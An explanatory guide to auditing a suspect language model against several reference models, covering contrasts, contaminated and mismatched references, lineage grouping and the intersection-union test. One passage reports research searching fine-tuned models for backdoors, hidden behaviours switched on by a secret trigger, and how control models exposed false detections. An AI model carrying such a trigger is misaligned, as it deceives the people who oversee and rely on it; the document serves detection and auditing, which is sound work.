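# How to combine evidence from several reference models when auditing a suspect model

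## What an audit with reference models compares

A reference-model audit statistically compares one machine-learning model, the suspect, with several reference models that the auditor believes lack a property the suspect may have. The property usually concerns undisclosed training, such as training on particular documents or on another company's model outputs. The auditor runs the same probes (texts, prompts or questions) through all the models and measures how much the suspect's results differ from those of each reference. Each reference gives a separate difference and a separate test. The differences often disagree, so the auditor needs a rule for combining them into a verdict.

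Five kinds of audit work this way. Training-data membership audits test whether a model learned from a given document or collection. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) does this with OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model. Benchmark-contamination audits test whether a model learned from the questions of a public test, and *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) works out how much leakage such an audit can detect. Distillation audits test whether a model was trained on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares each suspect with an earlier version from its own family. Derivation audits test whether a suspect is a modified copy of someone else's model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić,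 Baluta and Saxena, 2025) checks whether the suspect agrees more with its alleged parent than with unrelated models. Audits for hidden behaviours often compare a fine-tuned model (one with further, narrower training) with the base model it came from. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) ranks the words that fine-tuning made more likely.

### Why the suspect's own score says little

A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The mean log-likelihood per token is the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. Training on a text raises this value for that text, but a high value doesn't by itself show that the model was trained on it. Almost any competent model gives a standard software licence a high value, whether or not that copy was in its training data.

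Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021) made this argument for classifiers in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, before large language models were the usual target. An easy example scores high under both the suspect and a typical model trained on similar data, so the gap between the two scores is small. A large gap is harder to explain by easiness. On one image data set, subtracting a reference's score raised the area under the curve (AUC) from 0.676 to 0.731. The AUC is the probability that a random training example scores higher than a random example from outside the training set, with 0.5 as chance. On a harder image data set, the same subtraction lowered the AUC slightly, from 0.911 to 0.903.

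The cleanest measurement for language models comes from Banaei and colleagues, who re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The reference was the developer's released model, trained on otherwise identical data. On documents that appeared once in training, the suspect's log-likelihood alone gave an AUC of 0.519, barely better than guessing, and the best score that used no reference reached 0.566. Subtracting the reference's log-likelihood from the suspect's raised the AUC to 0.767.

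The same gap is larger in distillation. Rawat and colleagues trained small models on the outputs of known teachers, then tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates. Using raw likelihood, they identified the right teacher for 28.6% of one teacher's students and for none of the other two teachers' students, because raw likelihood is highest for outputs that any model can easily predict. After subtracting a reference, they identified the right teacher every time.

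### The score and the contrast

Subtracting a reference model's score corrects for how difficult a text is, but not for one model being better at that whole kind of text. In the OLMo 2 experiment, arXiv papers that neither model had trained on were still more likely under the altered model, by 0.0421 nats (natural-log units) per token, or about 4% higher probability per token. Most of the inserted material was other arXiv papers, and training on it had improved the model on arXiv papers in general. The effect of training on a specific arXiv paper was only 0.0232 nats per token. An auditor who looked at the raw difference between the two models would have mistaken the larger, general improvement for evidence of training on a specific paper.

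The remedy is a set of comparison texts: texts of the same kind that no model in the audit has seen. The suspect's score, s, is then

s = mean log-likelihood per token on the candidate texts − the same on the comparison texts.

Reference number j gets a score r_j, computed on exactly the same texts, and the contrast between the two models is

d_j = s − r_j.

Suppose the suspect averages −2.50 on the candidate texts and −2.60 on the comparison texts, so s is 0.10. A reference averages −2.70 and −2.74 on the same two sets, so r_j is 0.04 and the contrast is 0.06. The suspect is the better model on both sets, but the contrast removes that general advantage and leaves only its extra advantage on the candidate texts.

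The cancellation depends on comparison texts being of the same kind as the candidate texts. Banaei and colleagues took collections of 13 arXiv papers that the model had never trained on and compared them with posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. The test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) ran three leading detection methods in 335 evaluations and got the correct outcome in only 201. Differences between candidate and comparison texts were one of the main sources of false positives.

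Other audits replace the log-likelihood with another quantity, such as the rate at which two models produce the same next token. The contrast follows the same logic and can go wrong in the same ways.

### Noise, errors and power

A contrast is an average over a sample of probes, so it would differ somewhat with a different sample. The standard error measures how much the contrast would typically vary between samples. For independent probes, it equals the standard deviation of the per-probe differences divided by the square root of the number of probes. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the standard deviation was 0.0309 over 4,832 pairs of documents, which gives a standard error of about 0.0004 on a contrast of 0.0221. Ten answers to one question are not ten independent probes, and Shihab and colleagues point out that treating such answers as independent inflates the sample. Dividing a contrast by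 its standard error gives a z-value, which is the number of standard errors by which the contrast exceeds zero.

A test starts from a null hypothesis, which the auditor keeps unless there is strong evidence against it. For a single reference, the null hypothesis is normally that the true contrast is zero or less. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the true contrast were exactly zero, not the probability that the suspect is innocent. The auditor fixes a level in advance, commonly 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, this means a z-value above about 1.64. A valid test at that level rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

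The audit's false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging a suspect that lacks the property. It agrees with the test's level only if "lacks the property" and "the null hypothesis is true" are equivalent, and they are not when the reference is unsuitable. Much of the difficulty in combining references comes from this difference between the false-alarm rate and the level.

Power is the probability that the audit flags a suspect that does have the property. Without knowing it, nobody can interpret a negative result: "no evidence" may mean a clean model or a feeble audit. Shihab and colleagues give the limiting case, in which training on an item leaves no trace in the outputs that the auditor can see. The probability of a false alarm and the probability of a miss then add up to one for every possible test, which is no better than tossing a coin. Short of that, the number of probes needed grows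 roughly with the inverse square of the share of items that leaked, so a benchmark with 5% leakage needs about four times as many probes as one with 10%. (They also found that this formula gives unreliable budgets when the number of probes is small.)

Statistical power also depends on the reference. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs of documents to reach 80% power at the 5% level when the reference was the twin run. They needed 14 when it was a run that saw the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the published checkpoint from just before that training stage, which is the reference an outsider could most easily get.

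### Contaminated and mismatched references

Let θ be the amount by which the suspected property raises the suspect's score. Let c_j be the amount by which the same property raises the score of reference j, and m_j the difference between the two scores that has innocent causes, such as a newer training corpus. The true contrast, the value that d_j would approach with unlimited probes, is

δ_j = θ − c_j + m_j.

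The auditor wants θ and sees only an estimate of the whole sum. A contaminated reference has the property itself, so c_j is positive and the contrast shrinks. A mismatched reference differs from the suspect for innocent reasons, and a positive m_j inflates the contrast. (An innocent difference can also be negative and hide a signal, but the positive kind is the one that gets a clean model accused.)

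Contamination of a reference model is easy to overlook. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) used StableLM as a reference, although its training corpus overlapped heavily with the Pile, the collection of text under test. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, traced the public documentation of four model releases and found 1,060 dependencies on other models and data sets, in chains up to eight steps long. The developers themselves had not known about some of these, and the count excludes any undocumented dependencies. In their survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, Wu and Cao (2025) require a reference to resemble the target closely and its data to barely overlap with the target's, but they warn that both conditions are hard to meet in practice.

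A little contamination can greatly reduce an audit's power. Monitoring API traffic for attempts to copy a model is roughly analogous, with ordinary user queries as the reference pool. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), contaminating 1% of that pool with attackers' queries cut the detection of lightly mixed traffic from 59.7% to 31.0%. The false-alarm rate stayed at 1.1%, so it would not have alerted the operator to the problem.

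Mismatched controls are the more familiar problem in derivation audits. Nikolić and colleagues note that if the alleged parent is a specialised coding model and the controls are general-purpose models, ordinary similarity between two coding models looks like descent. Sometimes no good match exists. Rawat and colleagues found no suitable earlier relative for GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, so they used the far older GPT-2 XL and called the resulting conclusion highly uncertain.

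Even the suspect's own base model can be a poor match, because it lacks the harmless fine-tuning as well as any harmful fine-tuning. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) searched for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results looked like detections when the suspect was compared with the base model alone, but the controls showed that they were not. In one case, the method ranked the trigger just as high for a harmless control as for the suspect.

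Using more probes shrinks the standard error but does not change c_j or m_j. On the larger of their two benchmarks, Nikolić and colleagues raised the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000. The share of true derivations they caught rose from 56% to 77%, but the share of accusations that were correct fell from 95% to 92%, because the more sensitive test had begun to detect similarities that had innocent causes.

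The two simplest rules for combining references are prone to opposite errors. The all-references rule flags the suspect only if its contrast with every reference is significant. One thoroughly contaminated reference is therefore enough to make the auditor miss a property the suspect has, but mismatch can cause a false positive only if it affects every reference. The any-reference rule flags the suspect if at least one contrast is significant, so one badly mismatched reference is enough to flag a clean suspect. Contamination can make the auditor miss the property under this rule only if it has reached all the references.

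Adding references worsens each rule's weakness. If every reference independently had a 10% chance of contamination, a set of six would contain at least one contaminated model 47% of the time, and a set of twelve 72% of the time. The same calculation applies to mismatched references. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) observes that calibration gets harder with fewer references, so using only one or two doesn't solve the problem. In the derivation audits, fewer than 10% of accusations on the more varied benchmark were correct with random sets of only four controls.

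### Six invented references

We can compare the rules by applying them to the same invented data set. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model was trained on a collection of texts. The audit uses six reference models and 400 probes, each of which pairs a candidate text with a matched comparison text. Every contrast has a standard error of 0.012 nats per token.

| Reference | Contrast | z-value | Truth, unknown to the auditor |
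|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 5.0 | clean, well matched |
| 2 | 0.055 | 4.6 | clean, well matched |
| 3 | 0.070 | 5.8 | clean, well matched |
| 4 | 0.052 | 4.3 | clean, well matched |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.3 | contaminated |
| 6 | 0.140 | 11.7 | mismatched |

Tested separately, the contrast with reference 5 has a one-sided p-value of about 0.37, and each of the other five has a p-value below one in 100,000. With this standard error, a single comparison has 80% power to detect a true contrast of about 0.030. It would miss an effect of 0.022, the size Banaei and colleagues measured, roughly four times in ten. The six contrasts are also not independent. They all contain the same s, so if the suspect does well on these 400 probes by chance, all six rise.

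The last column makes the table look easier to interpret than it is. An auditor who sees only the numbers could suppose instead that the suspect is clean and that reference 5 is the only good match, because the two share some ordinary training that the other five references lack. The z-values don't rule this out. To do so, the auditor needs evidence from outside the table, above all about how the references were made.

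### Four claims an auditor might make

Before choosing a rule, the auditor has to decide what the verdict should mean. It could mean four things, each with its own null hypothesis, so each needs its own test.

- The suspect differs from every reference. The null hypothesis is that at least one of the six true contrasts is zero or less.
- The suspect differs from at least one reference. Here the null hypothesis is that all six true contrasts are zero or less.
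- The suspect differs from at least u of the K references, for a number u fixed in advance. The null hypothesis is that fewer than u of the true contrasts are above zero.
- The suspect differs from clean models in general. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's true score is one that a clean model could ordinarily have. The standard error of 0.012 is not enough to test this, because clean models also differ among themselves. The test needs the between-model spread, τ, which is the standard deviation of their true scores, and the auditor has only six references, two of them bad, from which to estimate it.

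## Choosing and vetting the reference models

An auditor has to find out how developers made the reference models before scoring anything. The work goes in this order:

1. State the counterfactual: the model that the suspect would have been without the suspected property.
2. List the available models that come close to it.
3. Examine each candidate's training history.
4. Exclude or label doubtful candidates before seeing any scores.
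5. Group the remaining references by lineage, so that models with a common base model, teacher or body of training data go together.

### Stating the counterfactual

The counterfactual needs to be more specific than "a clean model". If a developer is accused of fine-tuning a chat model on a competitor's outputs, the counterfactual is the same base model with the same instruction tuning (the training that makes a model follow requests), fine-tuned on similar questions whose answers came from elsewhere. If the accusation is that benchmark questions leaked into pretraining, the counterfactual is the same pretraining run without those questions.

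Writing this down shows what each candidate reference lacks. In the chat-model case, the plain base model lacks both the instruction tuning and the competitor's outputs. In the earlier notation, the exact counterfactual has c_j = 0 and m_j = 0, and its true contrast is θ. Real references fall short of this, and avoiding contamination often means accepting mismatch. A sibling released by the same developer in the same month may match the suspect very well, but it may also have had the same suspicious training. A model from five years earlier probably didn't have that training, but it differs from the suspect in almost every other way.

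### What a closer reference gains

Banaei and colleagues measured the value of a close match on its own, because none of their references had seen the inserted documents. They compared four situations, from an auditor with no reference to one with the exact counterfactual:

| Reference | AUC for single documents | Inserted documents caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Matched pairs needed for 80% power |
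|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.519 | 1.4% | not given |
| Published checkpoint from before the training stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Retrained model, same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

The published checkpoint is certainly clean, since it was saved before the documents were added to the training data. But it is a weak reference because it also lacks the 50 billion tokens of ordinary training that the suspect received in the same stage. With this reference, pooling ten documents gives an AUC of 0.771, about what the exact counterfactual gives for one document.

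Most of the gain comes from replacing the checkpoint with a retrained model. Using the exact counterfactual instead adds little, because two official runs that differed only in data order gave almost the same scores to texts that neither had seen (mean difference 0.0001 nats per token, standard deviation 0.0075). An auditor therefore needs something close to the developer's data but not the developer's random seed. The retrained model used the official data files, so Banaei and colleagues treat its results as an upper limit on what an outsider could achieve by rebuilding the mixture from a published description.

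Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise didn't make up for a poor reference model. It raised the share of documents caught from 3.8% to 8.8% with the exact counterfactual and from 3.7% to 8.1% with the retrained model, but only from 1.3% to 2.0% with the published checkpoint, where the AUC also fell to 0.562.

The suspect and reference models must also match in later training stages. To test whether the evidence would remain in a chat model, Banaei and colleagues put both the suspect and its twin through the developer's full post-training recipe, with the same data, order and seeds. Using the developer's finished chat model as the reference would have taken less work, but the two models might then have differed in more than the inserted documents. After the full recipe, 89% of the average effect remained.

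Where no suitable reference exists, an auditor can sometimes train one. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, fine-tuned 50 copies of a small Llama model on a teacher's written reasoning and another 50 on the data set's own answers to the same questions. The two groups differed only in what the copies learned to produce. At the 2% level, the resulting test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one. (With 50 clean references, the p-value cannot go below 1/51, or about 0.02.)

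That is a very good result under favourable conditions. Chen and Du assume that the auditor can imitate the suspect's training procedure and already has some of the questions used in it. Their clean references also never learned from another model's reasoning. A suspect that had innocently learned from some third model might also stand out from these references, but the experiments included no such suspect. For a frontier model, the cost of training dozens of references could rule out the method.

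### How a distillation verdict depends on its reference

Rawat and colleagues show how much can turn on one choice of reference. Their score for a candidate teacher T is

score(T) = mean log-likelihood per token of T's outputs under the suspect − the same under the reference.

The auditor computes this score for every candidate teacher and names the one with the highest. The other candidates' outputs serve as comparison texts. If the suspect is simply a better model than the reference, all the scores rise together, so only an extra gain on one teacher's outputs distinguishes that teacher from the rest.

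The perfect teacher identification mentioned earlier comes from tests on 19 students. Rawat and colleagues distilled three teachers into four small models, using two sets of mathematical prompts, and kept the 19 of 24 students that had improved at mathematics. They probed each student with the prompt set it had not been trained on. For one small student, the method worked after only 32 training examples. It also identified DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly released models. However, it needed R1's written reasoning, and its accuracy fell to zero when it had only R1's final answers.

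In these experiments the reference was the student's own starting model, which is the best reference an auditor could have. Rawat and colleagues then tried other references, using students that had started as Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct. With GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, accuracy was 100% when the reference was either the starting model or Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model of the previous generation. It was 0% when the reference was the base version of either model, which has had no instruction tuning. With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the teacher, accuracy was 100% with all four references.

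Rawat and colleagues conclude that the reference should match the student's instruction tuning. They don't explain why the base references failed with one teacher and not the other. A plausible reason is that, with a base model as reference, the score includes the effect of Meta's own instruction tuning, which probably favours text in the style of Llama chat models. This bias would favour the right answer when the teacher is a Llama chat model and a wrong one otherwise. If so, the perfect score with the Llama teacher was partly luck, and an auditor who had tested the base reference only on the Llama teacher's students would have judged it sound.

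Naming the most likely teacher assumes that the true teacher is on the list. To avoid this assumption, Rawat and colleagues measured the margin between the two highest scores and predicted distillation if it reached a threshold, which they set using students of known origin. They tested this on 76 cases, using each of the 19 students with each prompt set, once with the true teacher on the list and once without. They predicted 63 cases correctly when the threshold came from other students of the same teachers, but 46 when it came only from students of other teachers. Coin tosses would average 38.

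The size of the margin depended much more on the teacher than on the student. Reasoning models left large margins, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct left one so faint that the full test detected it in only one of its seven students. A threshold set on one kind of teacher is therefore wrong for the other. When Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list and used thresholds set on other teachers, the test flagged an innocent model in 5 of 19 cases. It never did so when the same teachers were included in setting the thresholds. They acknowledge that three teachers are few, but the result is a reason not to borrow a threshold from another audit.

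As a further safeguard, the full test requires the margin to significantly exceed the threshold on both prompt sets, and both must point to the same teacher. This rule detected six of the seven released students of DeepSeek-R1 and made no false accusations when R1 was off the list. It missed s1.1-32B because the margin on one prompt set was 0.105, below the threshold of 0.176, even though R1 ranked first on both sets and the p-value on the other was below 10⁻³³.

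Rawat and colleagues found no suitable older relative of GPT-OSS, and the available references were flawed in different ways. They used a separate test for traces of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model whose outputs contain unusually many special characters. The test replaces those characters with plain-text codes and measures how much worse the suspect then predicts the text, relative to a reference. Student models they had distilled from o1 showed a gap of 0.06 to 0.07. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was 0.83 with the much older GPT-2 XL as the reference and 0.32 with its smaller sibling, GPT-OSS-20B.

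The 95% intervals for these two gaps, 0.69 to 0.98 and 0.21 to 0.44, don't overlap, so the choice of probes cannot explain the difference. The sibling may have had the same exposure to o1 as the suspect, which would shrink the gap between them. GPT-2 XL predates years of ordinary progress in language modelling, which may inflate its gap to the suspect. Both gaps are significantly above zero, but neither can be used as an estimate of θ.

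### Examining training histories

Release dates are the easiest evidence to check. To examine QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, Rawat and colleagues used QwQ-32B-Preview, from November 2024, as the reference. It belongs to the same family as the suspect but predates the January 2025 release of the alleged teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so contamination by R1 is very unlikely. R1 ranked first by a wide margin, although Rawat and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

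Most histories take more work to trace. Adhikesaven and colleagues built a tool in which an AI agent reads a release's papers, documentation and code, then does the same for each model and data set that went into it. Depending on the release, 75% to 82% of the links they traced led outside the developer's organisation. Models mostly influenced one another through data. In the broadest count, 350 of the 1,654 links involved operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it, and only 28 involved a model inheriting another's weights.

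Two cases from Adhikesaven and colleagues show how a contaminated reference could pass a quick check. The main paper on DR Tulu, a research assistant model, names OpenAI models as the source of its training data. An appendix mentions another data set, and the code behind that data set uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. An auditor looking for distillation from Claude could easily have listed DR Tulu as clean. SmolLM3, a small open model, learned mathematics from web pages selected by a classifier trained on ratings from a Llama model. SmolLM3's documentation doesn't mention Llama as a source. Adhikesaven and colleagues did not measure whether such a remote influence would noticeably shift a contrast.

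Benchmark audits have a similar problem. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, appears in 43 training links and 25 evaluation links. Some of those training links reflect legitimate use of the benchmark's official training questions, but a reference model trained on those questions is a poor substitute for one with no exposure to the benchmark.

A manual search will miss many of a model's dependencies. Adhikesaven and colleagues spent many hours tracing a single model and still fell well short of a complete list. The best general-purpose AI system they tried found 314 verified links with one prompt, compared with 1,060 for their tool. They also warn that a model may appear to have few dependencies because its developer published little. An auditor should therefore treat a poorly documented model as doubtful, even if it has no known problems.

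### Excluding references before scoring

The auditor should record a decision on each candidate reference model, and the reason for it, before running the suspect model on the candidate texts. The auditor must exclude any reference with documented exposure to the suspected source. A reference with gaps in its history can be kept if the auditor labels it and records whether the main verdict will include it.

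The timing matters because one exclusion can decide the case. In the invented data set, the all-references rule clears the suspect only because of reference 5, whose contrast is 0.004. The other five contrasts are all significant, so the rule flags the suspect if reference 5 is excluded. An auditor who has already seen the scores can easily find a gap in reference 5's documentation, since almost every model has one. The exclusion would happen to be right in this example, but in another case the same reasoning would remove the one well-matched reference that protects an innocent suspect.

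Dropping even one reference after seeing the scores can double the false-alarm rate. Suppose the suspect and all six references are clean and exchangeable, so every ordering of their scores is equally likely. A rule that flags the suspect when it scores above every reference gives a false alarm one time in seven, or 14%. If the auditor can drop any one reference after seeing the scores, the suspect only needs to rank first or second to be flagged, which happens two times in seven, or 29%.

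Some later exclusions are legitimate because they rest on checks that don't involve the suspect's scores. For one group of arXiv papers, Banaei and colleagues had inserted text from the LaTeX source files, but the text of the matched held-out papers came from PDFs. The twin model had trained on neither, yet its scores separated the two kinds of text with an AUC of 0.84. The difference clearly came from formatting, so they left the group out of their pooled results.

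The researchers did most of their vetting before training began. They searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for overlaps of 40 words or more, and replaced 156 documents that the model might already have seen. They also chose their main score in advance and described most of the other analyses as exploratory. Auditors of somebody else's model can do the same, but they will rarely have the training data to search.

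### Grouping references by lineage

Six references can all pass these checks and still provide much less evidence than six unrelated models. If three of them come from one base model, a harmless quirk of that base model will probably appear in all three contrasts.

Comparing the weights of open-weight models can reveal common descent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on the fact that the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. If two models started from separate random weights, shuffling the units of one should make no systematic difference to how well its weights line up with the other's, whereas if one model descends from the other, shuffling destroys the alignment. Among 210 pairs of models with the same architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs.

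The test's definition of independence is narrow, though. Two models with separate random starts count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Inherited weights made up only 28 of the 1,654 links that Adhikesaven and colleagues counted, so a finding of independence leaves most kinds of shared lineage unexamined.

Likelihoods can reveal some of the relationships between models. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) scored 1,018 models on the same 10,000 texts and treated each model's list of scores as its position on a map. Models of the same type, such as Llama 2 or Mistral models, tended to cluster together. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) found similar clusters when it scored answers to prompts. An auditor can make such a map from neutral texts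 before using the candidate texts. The texts in the 2025 map came from the Pile, which some of the models had trained on, so an audit would do better with texts too recent for any of its models to have seen.

### How many references the auditor really has

Suppose that the true scores of K clean references vary with standard deviation τ, and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

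(τ²/K) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

With independent references it would be τ²/K. The effective number of references is the number of independent ones whose average would vary just as much:

K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits this formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If the correlations differ from pair to pair, ρ is their average.

An auditor might have six references, three from each of two lineages, with a correlation of 0.9 within a lineage and zero between the two. Of the 15 possible pairs, 6 lie within a lineage, so the average correlation is 6 × 0.9 / 15 = 0.36. The effective number of references is 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.36) = 6 / 2.8, or about 2.1. Adding six more references, three from each of the same lineages, raises it only to 2.2, while adding just one from a third, unrelated lineage raises it to about 2.8.

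Models from different lineages usually still make correlated errors. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge the same language problems, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The nine were therefore worth about 2.2 independent judges, and at that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) report a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open-weight models, equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

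A developer's name doesn't reliably indicate a model's lineage. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the second leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On both leaderboards, agreement was higher when the two models had the same developer, and also when both were highly accurate. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

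In other measurements, sharing a developer or model family had little or no effect on error correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 among 15 small models on estimation problems, with no detectable difference between same-family pairs and other pairs.

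Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing leading models with small open ones. The errors of the two groups had a correlation of only 0.07. Auditors can't always do this, because a much weaker model is usually a mismatched reference.

These correlations all concern wrong answers or judgements, but an audit needs the correlation between the reference models' scores on texts. Subtracting the score on comparison texts probably removes part of what the models share, so the published figures are only a rough guide. The auditor can measure the correlation directly by scoring the reference models on several dozen collections of neutral text, each with its own comparison texts, and correlating the results across collections. The six scores from the audit itself are not enough to estimate it because they give only one value per model.

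In the invented data, references 1 to 4 have similar contrasts, between 0.052 and 0.070, which looks like strong agreement. But if all four came from one base model and had a correlation of 0.9, they would be worth only about 1.1 independent references. It would then be much harder to dismiss the innocent explanation, in which reference 5 is the only good match.

Lineages also change the risk of contamination. The earlier calculation gave a 47% chance that at least one of six models is contaminated, if each has an independent 10% chance. If contamination instead affects whole lineages, and the six models come from two lineages of three models each, with a 10% chance per lineage, the chance of any contamination falls to 19%. But any contamination would then affect at least three of the six references, which is enough to corrupt even a median.

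A sensible precaution is to average the references within each lineage first and then treat each lineage as a single reference. This matters most when some lineages have many more references than others. With five references from one lineage and one from another, and the same correlations as before, a plain average of all six is equivalent to 1.5 independent references. Averaging within lineages first raises this to about 2.1.

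## Requiring the signal against every reference

The all-references rule flags the suspect only if every contrast is significant, which makes it the strictest way to combine the comparisons. It suits an auditor who mainly fears accusing an innocent developer. It needs no correction for the number of tests, but it can greatly reduce power.

### The intersection-union test

Statisticians call this rule an intersection-union test. Saikali and Berger (1998), in *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, credit it to Gleser (1973) and Berger (1982). In their example, a tester who wants to show that a product is acceptable has to show that it meets every one of several safety and efficacy standards.

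In an audit, the "standard" for reference j is a true contrast δ_j above zero. The two hypotheses are

H₀: δ_j ≤ 0 for at least one reference j

H₁: δ_j > 0 for every reference j.

The null hypothesis H₀ is a union of K simpler ones, one for each reference. The auditor tests each at the same level α, say 5%, and rejects H₀ only if all K tests reject. The rejection region for H₀ is therefore the intersection of the K tests' rejection regions. Equivalently, the auditor flags the suspect if the largest p-value, p_max, is at most α.

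This procedure has level α, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose H₀ is true. Then at least one reference, call it j*, has a true contrast of zero or less.
2. The largest p-value cannot be smaller than the p-value for j*. So whenever p_max is at most α, the p-value for j* is at most α too.
3. The test against j* is valid, so its p-value is at most α with probability no greater than α. The same limit therefore holds for p_max.

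The argument uses only one of the K tests, so it holds for any number of references and any dependence between the tests. This is useful here because every contrast contains the same suspect score and the references often share a lineage. The tests can also be of different kinds or use different numbers of probes, as long as each is valid on its own.

The all-references rule does not need a multiple-testing correction such as dividing α by K, because it gives a false verdict only if the auditor mistakenly rejects for every reference whose true contrast is zero or less. A correction is necessary when one mistaken rejection among many can produce the verdict. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) draws this contrast with the union-intersection method, which rejects as soon as one test does and therefore has to run each test at a level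 below α. Berger and Hsu (1996) used the intersection-union method for bioequivalence trials, which have to show that the body absorbs a generic drug neither much less nor much more than the original. Each of the two tests runs at the full 5%.

The auditor can't relax the 5% level either, even though the rule's false positive rate is often far lower. If all six true contrasts were exactly zero and the tests were independent, all six would reject about once in 64 million audits. But if one true contrast is zero and the other five are very large, the verdict depends entirely on the test of the zero contrast, which rejects 5% of the time, and the auditor doesn't know which case applies.

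### Which innocent suspects the rule protects

When the suspect and the references are all clean, θ and every c_j are zero, so the true contrast δ_j equals the mismatch m_j. If even one reference has a mismatch of zero or less, H₀ is true and the audit flags the suspect at most 5% of the time, however poor the other references are.

If every mismatch is positive, H₀ is false even though the suspect is clean, and more probes make a false accusation more likely. This could easily happen when the suspect is newer than all its references, since a year of ordinary progress may push all the contrasts in the same direction. It can also happen by luck. A clean suspect exchangeable with K clean references has the highest true score with probability 1/(K + 1), and with enough probes every contrast will then be significant.

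Adding well-chosen references from new lineages therefore protects the suspect in a way that adding probes doesn't.

### How much power the rule loses

The rule cannot have more power than its weakest test. Suppose an auditor runs five independent tests, each against a different clean reference and each with a 90% chance of detecting the property. The audit then flags a guilty suspect with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

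If one reference has the property to the same degree as the suspect, the true contrast between them is zero, and that reference's test rejects only 5% of the time. The combined power falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or 0.033. The right-hand column below shows the same calculation with about 84% more probes, which raises the power of each test against a clean reference from 90% to 99%.

| Fully contaminated references, out of five | Power, if each clean test has power 0.90 | Power, if each clean test has power 0.99 |
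|---|---|---|
| None | 0.590 | 0.951 |
| One | 0.033 | 0.048 |
| Two | 0.002 | 0.002 |

With clean references, the loss of power comes only from noise, and the auditor can recover it by using more probes. Reaching 80% power takes about 1.9 times as many probes with six independent tests as with one, and about 2.3 times as many with twelve. Positive correlation between the tests reduces the number of probes needed, because the tests then tend to succeed together. Neither more probes nor correlation helps with a fully contaminated reference, because its test rejects 5% of the time however many probes there are. The whole audit therefore can't have power above 5%.

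Partial contamination is less damaging if the effect is large. In the invented data set, if the property raises the suspect's score by 0.060 and a reference's by half as much, the true contrast is 0.030 and the test against that reference still has about 80% power. If the property raises the reference's score by three quarters as much, the contrast is 0.015 and the power is about 35%.

An auditor rarely knows that a reference is contaminated, so it is more useful to average the all-references rule's power over the possible cases. If each of six references independently has a 10% chance of full contamination, the average power is about 55%, even with unlimited probes. With twelve such references, it is about 30%. If contamination instead affects whole lineages, and the six references come from two lineages that each have a 10% chance of it, the average is about 81%. The careful vetting described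 earlier therefore matters more under this rule than under any other.

Statisticians have looked for less conservative tests of the same null hypothesis. Saikali and Berger describe one for two independent tests. It rejects if both p-values are at most 0.05, or if both lie between 0.05 and 0.10, and so on in steps of 0.05 up to 0.50. Its level is still 5%. When both true contrasts are zero, it rejects 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.25% for the simple rule.

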